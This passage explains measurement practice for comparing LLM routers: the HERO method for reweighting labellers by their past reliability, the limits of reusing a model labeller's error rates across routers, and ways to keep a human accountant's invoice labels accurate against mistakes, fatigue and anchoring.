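The firm will test new routers every few months, so it would help to reuse what it learnt about its labellers. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for companies that get most of their labels from less specialised workers or models and only a few from experts. The method uses expert labels from earlier rounds to estimate how often each labeller recognises a defect and how often each correctly passes a sound item. In the new round, it needs no expert labels and gives more weight to reliable labellers. It also uses information available in both rounds, such as features of the prompts, to make the estimate more precise.

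They tested it on 3D objects made by generative models. The seven labellers agreed with the experts on anywhere from less than 40% to more than 80% of items. Two labellers who had worked on one model's output did not work on the next model's, and the others did different shares of the work in each round. A simple comparison of the two rounds could therefore show a difference in quality that was really due to the change in labellers.

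In the defect test, the experts' labels implied a defect rate of 24%. A majority vote of the ordinary labellers gave an average estimate of 11%, and HERO gave an estimate of 29%. HERO's typical error was 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the majority vote. An error of 8 points is still far too large for choosing between two similar routers.

Ruan and colleagues assume that each labeller is as reliable in the new round as before, and that labellers make mistakes independently. The second assumption is doubtful for a panel of language models. Every labeller in the new round must also have worked in an earlier one, but a newly released model has no earlier record, and its predecessor's record is a poor substitute because of label drift.

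Earlier rounds can be especially misleading about how well a model labeller judges a particular router's answers. Suppose that in A's round the labeller marked 90% of A's right answers as right and 90% of its wrong answers as wrong. If the firm used those rates to correct B's agreement score of 94%, it would conclude that B is 105% accurate. A's rates don't apply to B because the labeller shares far more errors with B than with A, so the firm needs some new human labels for each router it measures.

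### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the accountant's answers as correct. If the accountant mislabels a random 3% of invoices, B's measured accuracy will be 85.7% on average instead of 88%. More labels from the same accountant wouldn't correct this.

A second accountant can label a random 50 of the 200 invoices without seeing the first one's labels. If they disagree on six, the firm should find out why before it calculates any scores. If the cause is an unclear rule, the firm has to settle the rule and relabel every affected invoice. Testing the instructions on 20 or 30 invoices first would catch many of these problems with less relabeling. Two accountants can also misread a rule the same way, so whoever wrote the payment policy should check a few invoices on which they agree.

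Some items have no single right answer. Land and Bikel found benchmark questions with duplicate options and others whose answer depended on a convention. The firm can drop such items or accept either answer, but it should decide without knowing which router would benefit.

Tired people make more mistakes, so if the accountant labels the invoices supplier by supplier, those mistakes will be concentrated among the last suppliers. A random order spreads them across suppliers. The firm can also have the accountant relabel 20 of the morning's invoices late in the day, and shorten the sessions if many answers change.

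Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion already seen, is more dangerous here because it biases human labels towards the model's. If the accountant saw the model's answers and accepted half of the wrong ones, B's measured accuracy would be 91%, halfway between its true accuracy and its agreement score, and the correction would shrink from 6 points to 3. The accountant should therefore label the random sample without seeing any model's answer. When reviewing disagreements, the accountant can see both answers, but in random order and without knowing which system gave which.

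If the firm wants to use suggestions to save time elsewhere, it can first measure how much wrong suggestions increase accountants' errors. It could take invoices whose right answers it already knows, attach wrong suggestions to a random half, and compare the accountants' error rates on the two halves.

Even careful experts disagree. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts judged models' answers to management problems, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Adding new models to such a benchmark also becomes harder once the original experts are unavailable, because every new answer needs a new judgement. Invoice labels last longer. Once an accountant has marked an invoice "query", the firm can score any future router against that label until the payment policy changes.
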